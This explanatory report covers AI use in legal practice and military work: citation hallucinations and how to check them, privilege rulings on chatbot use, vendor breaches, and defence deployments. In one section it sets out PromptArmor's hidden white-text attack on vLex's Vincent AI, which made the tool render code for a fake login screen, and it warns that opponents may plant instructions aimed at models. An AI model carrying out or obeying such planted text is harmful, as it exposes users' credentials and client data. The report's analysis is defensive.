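Lawyers support the statements in a court brief mostly by citing authorities, chiefly statutes and earlier decisions. Each citation is a claim to the judge that the source supports the statement. Threat intelligence analysts also have to tie claims to sources, but a lawyer signs the brief and answers to the court for every citation in it.

### Four kinds of error

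In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings.

An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because anyone who looks it up will find nothing. Other errors are harder to catch because they involve real cases or leave nothing in the text to look up.

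| Error | What is in the brief | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A plausible name and reference that match no decision | Look up the reference in a legal database |
| False quotation | A real case, with quoted words that it doesn't contain | Search the decision for the words |
| Unsupported point | A real case that decided something else, or the opposite | Read the relevant part of the decision |
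| Missed authority | No mention of a case that the court needs to know about | Search separately for cases on the other side |

Even an accurate quotation may not support the point it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on matters such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A quotation from a Texas ruling may not support a claim about Ohio law, and a later decision may have overturned that ruling.

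### What a legal database fixes

Newer models don't always make fewer citation errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of the citations from early models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

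Retrieval from a legal database reduces invented citations because the model can copy the name and reference of a real decision. The software can also link each citation to the decision, but the link proves only that the decision exists. The model still writes the sentence about the decision and can misstate what the court decided.

The search can also cause errors. It usually selects passages with wording similar to the question, but a court's decision can include the losing side's arguments and old rules that the court goes on to reject. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer from LexisNexis's tool that presented a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. In another example, an answer from Westlaw's tool attributed a position to a court that was only reporting it as the defendant's.

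If the search misses the right case, the model may use a similar one. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with excerpts from US decisions in which a court cites a case and summarises its holding, the point of law it decided. He hid the summary and asked models to pick the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly small, cheap models, running with little or no reasoning, and a multiple-choice test is much simpler than legal research. But the result helps explain how models come to cite real cases for the wrong point.

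### Tests of commercial research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three commercial tools and GPT-4 between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty questions were about general legal research and 70 about a particular place or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

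The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

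All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no database. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often gave an incomplete answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, about a fifth of the answers from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with more than two-fifths of those from each of the other tools.

Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote its statements first and then suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. A lawyer would then have no citation to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

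These results are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covered neither Lexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. The test also included questions designed to expose weaknesses, so its error rates don't show how often lawyers received wrong answers in daily work.

Vals AI published a newer comparison, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and Vals gave the questions to ChatGPT, three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%.

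The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%, partly because the lawyers' shorter answers left out some of the expected points. When the products gave an answer, ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the specialised products. The specialised products scored six points higher on sources. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average.

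The graders gave partial credit, so 80% accuracy doesn't mean that 20% of the answers contained a hallucination, and the scores can't show whether tools have improved since the Stanford study. Vals also let vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. At least one participant is a Vals customer. A firm choosing between Westlaw and Lexis would learn more by testing both on questions its lawyers have already answered.

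### Charlotin's database

By Demir's count, Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court cases in October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. That month Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, found that just over two-thirds of the cases in the database came from the United States.

The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented or false AI material, plus a few in which AI use was only suspected. The number of false citations is certainly higher than its count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions are hard to find. Missed authorities are especially unlikely to appear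 in the database, because they leave nothing false in the brief.

Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so the total can't show how often lawyers make these errors or which tools are more reliable. ChatGPT appears most often among the mainstream chatbots, but it may also have the most users. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable, but that conclusion requires knowing how many people use each kind.

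Trends are uncertain too. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, but those counts may rise because decisions can enter the database late. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of about 712 around the end of 2025, whereas Demir's figures imply 939 from before 2026.

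### Where checking failed

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs by Steven Howe, whom a lower court had appointed to defend a man convicted of drug offences. A member of Howe's staff had uploaded the court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel to produce a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

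All the authorities in question were real, but three quotations were false. The brief also misstated the result of an earlier case, in which the court had upheld a longer sentence, not reversed it. Howe had added to the draft without adequately checking what was already there. Reading that earlier decision would have exposed both a false quotation and the misstated result. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

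In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk found false quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, so the clerk's check did not cover the text he filed. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI.

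Large firms make the same mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's oldest firms, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). Some were reportedly invented passages attributed to real cases, while the firm described others as clerical. This was the firm's own admission, not a sanctions ruling, but it shows that even a firm with money and staff can fail to check quotations against their sources. Blaze News also reports that a lawyer at Latham & Watkins used Claude to write a citation for a real academic journal and got a false title and false authors, which shows that formatting can introduce errors even when the source is sound.

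Courts don't respond consistently to errors in filings. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge called the number of errors "astonishing" and wanted sanctions. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 cases in *After the Hallucination* and found that delay, concealment and blaming others often affected how severe the consequences were. A lawyer who finds an error after filing should therefore tell the court promptly.

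### A checking procedure

A lawyer can catch all four kinds of error by working through the finished draft in this order:

1. Open every authority in a legal database or on the court's website, and confirm its name, court, date and reference. A copy or summary from the model doesn't count, as *Mata* showed.
2. Compare each quotation with the decision word for word, and check the page number.
3. Read enough of the decision to write down in one line what the court decided. Check that the words are the court's own and not a party's argument or a dissent. Then compare that line with the sentence in the brief, and use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, to see whether the decision is still good law.
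4. Search for contrary authority without starting from the model's list of cases. One way is to look for decisions by the same court in which the other side won on this point.
5. Record who checked each citation, when, and in which version of the draft. If anyone changes a citation or the sentence it supports, or has a model do so, check it again.

The record should name the person who read each case, because someone can approve a whole brief without reading the cases in it. In *Farris*, the court said that leaving staff to supervise the AI draft fell short of the lawyer's duties.

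Software can help with the first two steps. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave models access to the web and a free legal database. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, including 95.2% of the altered quotations but 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. About six in ten of its warnings were false. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 missed more than a third of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct.

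The free database lacked some genuine cases, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of those as errors. The database also had no information on whether a case was still good law. None of the planted errors was a missing authority, so the experiment did not test the fourth step. After confirming that such a checker meets the firm's confidentiality duties, a firm can use it to decide what to examine first, but a lawyer still has to open the citations that it passes.

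### What checking costs

Suppose a model's draft saves a lawyer four hours of research and writing. It cites 30 authorities, and the first three steps take six minutes for each. Those steps take three hours, so the lawyer saves one hour overall.

The search for contrary authority could easily use up that hour, as could replacing three bad citations at 20 minutes each. If each citation took eight minutes to check instead of six, checking alone would take the full four hours. A lawyer who writes a brief unaided reads the cases along the way, so part of the time the model appears to save is reading the lawyer has to do later.

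Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document, which adds to the checking. Cutting ten citations that the argument doesn't need would save an hour. If the model saved the same four hours on a memo with five authorities, checking them would take half an hour, for a net saving of three and a half hours.

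## Client confidentiality, legal privilege and hostile documents

A lawyer can't undo the disclosure of a client's secret the way they can correct a bad citation before filing a brief. The duty of confidentiality covers almost everything a lawyer learns about a client's affairs. Legal privilege is narrower, but it lets a client withhold certain communications with a lawyer, and material prepared for litigation, even when a court or an opponent demands them. US law protects the litigation material under a separate rule, the work-product doctrine. An AI tool can put all these protections at risk because several companies may handle a document between the upload and the answer.

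### Where an uploaded document goes

Suppose an associate at a law firm uploads a client's internal investigation report to an AI tool that the firm rents as a cloud service, and asks for a summary. The supplier stores the report, copies its text into a search index and sends passages to a model, which often runs on another company's computers.

| Stage | Who may be able to read the report | What decides this |
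|---|---|---|
| Upload | The team on the case, or the whole firm | The visibility setting of the folder |
| Storage | The supplier's administrators and its hosting company | Access controls, encryption keys and contract terms on staff access |
| Retrieval | Anyone whose question brings up a passage | Whether the search checks the user's permissions |
| Model supplier | The company that runs the model, and perhaps its human reviewers | Terms on training, human review and subcontractors |
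| Logs | Administrators, support staff, and an opponent who obtains a court order | Log settings, retention period and terms on legal demands |
| Deletion | Anyone who can reach a remaining copy, such as a backup | Deletion terms, and any duty to preserve evidence |

The first of these settings is easy to get wrong. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* shows that users of Vincent AI, vLex's legal research tool, can share a collection of documents with authorised individuals or with the whole organisation. A user who makes the wrong choice exposes the report to colleagues, even without an attack.

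The firm usually has a contract with the tool's maker, not with the model supplier, so it has to find out what the maker has agreed with that supplier. A promise not to train models on the firm's data doesn't necessarily stop the supplier from keeping prompts for a month and letting its staff read some of them to look for misuse. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) therefore advises companies to check the terms on retention, deletion, human review and subcontractors as well as training.

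Deleting a chat doesn't guarantee that the provider erases it. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), the order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Katten also says that anyone with a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit must keep relevant prompts, outputs and account settings. A law firm therefore needs a tool that deletes data on schedule but can suspend deletion for a single case.

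A firm can avoid relying on a model supplier by running a model on its own hardware, but it then takes on the supplier's work. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, points out that the firm becomes responsible for encryption, managing the keys and verifying that data and logs have been deleted. It also warns of malicious models on widely used download sites.

### The Filevine flaw

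Some leaks from legal AI products have nothing to do with the model. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) describes an example from Filevine, which sells case-management software with AI features to law firms. While looking for a demo, the researcher found a page on a Filevine site that never finished loading. The page's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained the address of a service that recommended folders for a project.

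The researcher sent this service a made-up project name without logging in. The reply included an administrator's token for a law firm's account with Box, a file storage company. A search of that account for the word "confidential" returned nearly 100,000 results. The researcher then stopped and reported the flaw on 27 October 2025. Filevine confirmed on 21 November that it had fixed the flaw, and the post describing it appeared on 3 December.

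After talking to Filevine, the researcher wrote that the flaw affected one law firm and a "non-production instance", meaning a copy of the software outside normal customer use. But the researcher also wrote that the token gave access to the firm's current files, so the label is not very reassuring. A test for prompt injection would not have found this flaw, because the service gave the token to anyone who sent a request in the right format.

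The Filevine researcher reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. At DocketWise, which makes software for immigration lawyers, an intruder had access from September 2025, and the breach exposed the personal information of 116,666 people. ComplexDiscovery's *When Your Legal Tech Vendor Gets Breached* reports that the platform's case files include asylum applications and passport data. Buyers of legal AI still have to ask the security questions they would ask about any supplier that holds client files.

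### Ethical walls and a shared search index

An ethical wall keeps lawyers away from the files of a client whose interests conflict with those of their own client. Firms often enforce it in the document management system, which checks a user's permissions before opening a file. The system can also restrict access to the files of any other case, or matter, to the people working on it.

A search index can bypass these checks. Software builds a firm-wide index by logging in with an account that can read every file, splitting the text into passages and storing copies of them. The copies sit outside the document management system, so its checks don't apply unless the developer adds them to the search.

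Suppose a firm advises two rival bidders for the same company, with both clients' consent and an information barrier between the teams. A lawyer for the first bidder asks the firm's assistant what price would be reasonable. The assistant searches the firm's documents and adds a passage from the other team's valuation memo to the prompt. Its answer includes the most the second bidder is willing to pay. The lawyer did not try to get around the barrier and may not know where the figure came from, but the firm may still have to stop acting for one or both clients.

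Copying each file's permissions into the index helps only while the copies are current. If the firm puts up an ethical wall between a team and a client's files at noon, and the index updates overnight, that team can still search the files all afternoon. Removing forbidden sources from the finished answer is too late, because the model has already used them. Telling the model not to mention other clients isn't reliable either. Summaries can also expose restricted material, because a summary of a confidential memo saved in a shared folder usually gets the folder's permissions and not the memo's.

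A safer search checks which matters the user may open at that moment and searches only those. Sacra's *DMS as AI Gatekeeper* says sellers of document management systems argue that their products should control what AI can access. That would keep access decisions in the system that already holds the permissions, though it would also help the sellers keep customers. Filevine advertises an assistant that lets lawyers ask questions about all of their matter data, including conflict checks and settlement histories. A buyer should find out whether "all" means everything in the firm or only what the user may open.

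### Hidden text in Vincent AI

In December 2025 PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, described an attack on Vincent AI that began with an uploaded document. The researchers had hidden a fake witness quotation in it, in white text on a white background. In the quotation, the witness described a piece of HTML, the code that web pages are written in, and then gave the HTML itself.

The researchers asked Vincent to list the direct quotations in the document. Vincent's list included the false one, and the browser ran the code as though it were part of the vLex website. The code covered the screen with a page from the researchers' server that looked like the vLex login window. If a lawyer had typed a password there, an attacker would have received it.

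PromptArmor calls this a prompt injection, although the hidden text contained no instruction to the model. Vincent did what the user asked and copied the quotation accurately. A filter that looks for commands could easily miss such text, so the chat window has to provide the protection by displaying code from a document as plain text.

The researchers also got the browser to run small programs from Vincent's answers. Because Vincent saved its chats, such a program could run again whenever someone opened the conversation. PromptArmor infers that an attacker could have stolen the token that keeps a user logged in and used it to reach client data. PromptArmor did not find a way to take over vLex's servers or to extract one customer's data from another's account. vLex changed the product as PromptArmor recommended before the article appeared.

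### Why an opponent might plant text

PromptArmor advises firms to forbid uploads from unverified internet sources. Litigators can't apply this rule to documents from the other side, because they have to read them. Court rules can oblige a company to hand over emails that damage its own case, and the company benefits if the opposing law firm's software overlooks those emails or summarises them as routine. A stolen login could help the company even more, since it might reveal the opposing client's strategy or the lowest settlement that client would accept.

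The opponent also knows who will receive the documents and roughly when, which makes it easier to write text for a particular tool. This gives parties a motive but does not show that they do it. A lawyer who planted such text would risk their career, and the text would remain in the file as evidence against them. But an employee or witness could add it before any lawyer saw the document.

Before giving a document to the AI tool, a firm can use software to flag text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as white or tiny characters. The firm should keep the original, because the hidden text may become evidence.

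### Professional duties

The American Bar Association publishes model conduct rules that US states adapt for their own lawyers. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion is guidance and does not bind state regulators.

The opinion requires lawyers to understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, to check its output, and to supervise the staff and suppliers who use it for them. Lawyers must also get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a self-learning tool, which may reuse what it receives, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion warns that such a tool can carry one client's information into another client's matter even if only the firm's own lawyers use it. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend, including time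 spent checking, but not for the time the tool saved.

Goodman, a journalist, collected advice from UK practitioners for the *Law Society Gazette*. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told her that firms should examine a supplier's subcontractors as carefully as the supplier itself, find out where the supplier stores prompts and outputs, and put its assurances in the contract. Peter Wright of Digital Law described an AI assistant that joined his client's video meetings and recorded everything. Third parties on the call couldn't turn it off. He thinks recording people this way without their prior consent breaches UK data protection law.

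Gunderson Dettmer advises companies to turn off or tightly control AI assistants that record conversations when talking to their lawyers, because the recording creates another copy of the conversation and may give an outside company access to it.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Clients can endanger privilege without telling their lawyers. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, learned that he was the target of a federal investigation and then used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, but he later gave them the reports. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with the chatbot.

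In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected documents Heppner had created with Claude. In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing, because Claude is not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He considered the question of purpose closer, but decided it against Heppner because his lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

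The work-product argument failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them. Although he did not have to decide the question, Rakoff added that if a lawyer had directed the work, Claude might arguably have acted as the lawyer's agent, and privilege could then apply.

A footnote may matter more to ordinary clients. Heppner's lawyers had suggested in passing that some of his prompts contained information they had given him. Rakoff answered that even if it was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic. On that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's advice into a public chatbot to get a simpler explanation could lose privilege in the advice itself.

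Thomson Reuters' *Is your client’s legal advice training AI?*, written for Australian lawyers, treats that question as unsettled. It suggests starting each advice with a clear summary, so that clients have less reason to paste it into a chatbot. (The company also recommends its own product, CoCounsel, as a closed alternative.)

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They warn that the same reasoning could strip privilege from a defendant who used an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result, arguing that a chatbot acts as a party to the conversation. The two sides disagree about whether typing into a chatbot is more like using software or talking to an outsider.

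### Rulings that protected chatbot conversations

Several civil courts have protected conversations with public chatbots as work product rather than under attorney-client privilege. A client can generally lose attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with any outsider, while work-product protection usually survives unless the material reaches an opponent or becomes much more likely to reach one.

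In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided a week before Rakoff's written opinion, a Michigan magistrate judge refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her ChatGPT material. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) quotes the judge as calling AI programs "tools, not persons", which meant that using one did not disclose anything to an opponent. The judge also found the material irrelevant to the case, so the result did not depend on the work-product ruling alone.

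Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, reached a similar conclusion in Colorado about a man representing himself in an employment case. She noted that email also passes through other companies' systems, yet people don't give up all privacy by using it. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case whose defendant had a lawyer. The federal rule for civil cases protects material a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. But she ordered the plaintiff to name the AI tool he had used, because he appeared to have put his opponent's confidential information into it.

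A Texas court went further in June 2026 and protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company executive who was not a lawyer. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately before ruling. He relied on Texas procedural rules, so the ruling may not carry over to other states. The executive had to identify every document from the lawsuit that he had given ChatGPT, according to Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026).

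The next day a New York judge blocked a lender's subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man representing himself. The subpoena covered his prompts, uploads and outputs, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. An opponent may therefore seek records from the AI company instead of the user, so a supplier's duty to give notice of legal demands matters.

A Massachusetts court ruled the other way in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*. A businessman who had a lawyer asked his partner to put letters about a disputed loan into ChatGPT and draft a reply. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* explains that the judge refused work-product protection because neither the partner nor ChatGPT was the businessman's representative, and no lawyer had directed the work.

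These are trial-level rulings, and none settles the question nationally. In most of the cases where the user won, the user had no lawyer. The Texas case is the main exception. A client who has a lawyer should therefore ask the lawyer before using a chatbot on the case. Gunderson Dettmer cautions that a business account with strict confidentiality terms supports a claim of privilege but does not create the privilege.

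Lawyers' own prompts have better protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge held that prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. But the plaintiffs had used some of ChatGPT's answers in their complaint, and Katten reports that this waived the protection for the related prompts. A lawyer who plans to file a chatbot's answer as evidence should assume that the other side will see the prompts that produced it.

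### Court orders on the other side's documents

A law firm also has duties to its opponent. In US lawsuits the parties often exchange confidential documents under a protective order, which limits who may see them. Uploading those documents to an AI tool may break the order even if the firm's client has agreed.

In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract met three conditions. The provider may not store or use the inputs to train or improve its model. It may share them with another company only if the service requires it and the other company accepts equally protective terms. It must let the party remove or delete the information on request. She acknowledged that these conditions rule out most free or cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

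This clause falls short of the "zero data retention" that Akin says courts are requiring. It forbids storage for training, but the right to have data deleted on request would be pointless if the provider never kept any.

A Kansas court was stricter in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, banning public AI tools for every document exchanged in the case, including those not marked confidential, and allowing only closed systems. It accepted the defendants' argument that nobody can practically recover data once a public tool has trained on it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* notes that the penalty for breaking such an order is still unsettled. A tool that satisfies one court may not satisfy another, so a lawyer should read the order in the case before uploading anything from the other side.

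### Questions for a supplier

A firm should ask the vendor to put each answer in the contract or show it as a setting the firm can inspect, because a sales page does not bind the vendor.

- Which companies receive our documents, prompts and outputs, and in which countries do they store them?
- Does a contract forbid every one of those companies from training on our data?
- How long does each company keep documents, index copies, logs and backups? Can we delete them early, or suspend deletion for one lawsuit?
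- Which employees can read our data, including at the model supplier, and can we see a record of each time they do?
- Does the search check a user's current permissions before it retrieves anything? How soon does a new ethical wall take effect?
- Do any test or demonstration systems hold keys to real client files?
- Does the chat window treat code and images from documents as harmless text?
- Will you tell us about a subpoena or government demand in time for us to challenge it?

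The firm can check some of these answers itself. For example, it can put a made-up phrase in a file behind an ethical wall, then have a lawyer who is barred from that file ask the assistant about it. If the answer contains the phrase, the wall has failed. Kennedy, in the interview with Goodman, recommends monitoring suppliers continually, because one that passed its first review may later add an AI feature that sends documents somewhere new.

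## Military and intelligence deployments

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also depend on outside suppliers and search shared archives, but their errors can kill people and most of their records are secret. They use language models for office work on unclassified networks, analysis on classified networks, and decision support in military operations.

| Use | What the model reads | Who controls updates | What an error can cause |
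|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Plans, policies, contracts and files that staff upload | The supplier makes new versions, and the military tests and admits them | A flawed order or a false statement to lawmakers |
| Classified analysis | Intelligence reports, intercepted messages and captured documents | The same, but on a network the supplier may be unable to reach | A missed warning, or a wrong assessment that later reports repeat |
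| Operational decisions | Reports on friendly and enemy forces, maps and sensor data | The makers of the model and of the command software, with the military testing both together | An attack on the wrong people, or a system that fails during a battle |

When a language model analyses captured devices or intercepted messages, an enemy has written some of the text it reads. The enemy can plant false reports, or instructions aimed at the model, on a laptop they expect to lose or in a message they expect someone to intercept.

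### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the US defence department's AI platform, began with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added military versions of ChatGPT, supplied by OpenAI, and Grok, supplied by Starshield AI. More than 1.7 million people had used the platform by then, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The military version of ChatGPT lets users chat, upload files, keep projects and build custom assistants.

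Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the Navy ordered its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. A former defence official said the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency help test each model's security before it joins the platform. OpenAI says that the data stays within the government's environment and that it doesn't use the data to train its public or commercial models.

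The department has accredited both new models at Impact Level 5, its cloud-security standard for certain sensitive but unclassified information. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) instead places GenAI.mil's suppliers at Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified work. That can't describe the platform as a whole, because in the same article the department's chief AI officer describes higher classification levels as a plan. Anyone who approves a connection should check the accreditation of the particular model and network rather than rely on the brand.

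The department's best-known example of time saved comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise. According to Military Times, the department told Congress that nine writers finished the order in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This comparison is the department's own, and it doesn't show how many errors the order contained or how long the staff spent finding them.

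Pentagon and OpenAI officials don't intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. But office work can affect an operation, for example if a planner relies on a wrong estimate of how much fuel a unit has. It can also affect civilian oversight of the military. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials using the platform for reports to the lawmakers who oversee their department. Lawmakers are less likely than the officials' close colleagues to notice a wrong figure.

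### Need-to-know and harmless facts

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but they may see only the ones they need for their work. This need-to-know rule limits what a single spy or careless employee can reveal.

The more files a model can search, the more likely it is to find the one that answers the question. But if it searches everything at the user's clearance level, an analyst who studies one country's navy can receive a passage about an agent in another country's government. The analyst has broken no rule but now knows something that could get the agent killed.

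A system can prevent this by checking the user's permissions before each search, as a law firm should do for its ethical walls, if the permissions reflect need-to-know. These checks don't prevent the aggregation that Olness warned about, in which individually harmless records together reveal a secret.

Suppose a supply clerk on an unclassified network asks why a depot has run short of winter clothing. The model retrieves three records: an order for 600 sets of arctic clothing, a notice cancelling an engineering battalion's leave in March, and a request for transport aircraft to a northern airfield. Its answer is that the battalion is probably deploying there in March. Each record is harmless on its own, and the clerk is allowed to open all three, but the answer reveals a unit, a place and a date.

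Labels on the records don't help here. Under a common rule, an answer takes the highest classification of any of its sources, but all three sources are unclassified. Nobody can label the combinations in advance, because 1,000 documents contain 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. A patient person could always have put the records together, but only after suspecting a connection and finding them. The model does this in seconds, even when the user suspects nothing and only wants to know about coats.

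The simplest protection is to let the model search only the files needed for the task, so the clerk's assistant would see clothing orders but not flight requests or leave notices. In intelligence work, however, analysts are supposed to connect facts from different places, and a narrow search can miss a warning. An agency can let a small team run broad searches on a more highly classified network and have a classification specialist review the results before they go to anyone else. It should also record which documents went into each answer so that, if someone misuses an account, investigators can work out what it exposed.

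In September 2025 an internal US Army memo rated a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) "very high risk". Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building the system for the Army to connect soldiers, sensors and commanders. According to the memo, any authorised user could reach all of its applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and the Army could neither track what users did nor verify that the software was secure. After the memo became public, the Army said it had dealt with the faults, and Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. The faults were in ordinary software, not in a language model, but a model connected to such a system could search all of that data for any user.

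### Classified analysis and operations

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Most public information about this use comes from lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the defence department has used through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude Gov for analysing foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

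An analyst with enough time can compare a model's summary with the original reports. A commander in battle has less time to check the model's output and can't reverse a strike. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes a description of how automation could extend to a model identifying a target, deciding that it meets the criteria for an attack and launching the weapon. The description is hypothetical and isn't evidence that the department has used Claude in this way.

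Secrecy keeps outsiders from judging how well these deployments work. They can't see the department's test results, how much a model contributed to a particular decision or how often a person overruled it. A serious error may stay secret along with the operation in which it happened, so a low number of known failures on classified networks is no evidence of a low failure rate. Triage agents and legal research tools have public tests, though these are imperfect.

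Anthropic may also know little about how the department uses Claude Gov, because it can't read the department's prompts or observe the use directly. Its terms have always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company would have to learn of a violation from someone else.

### Anthropic and the defence department

Anthropic and the department fell out over those terms. In autumn 2025 they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

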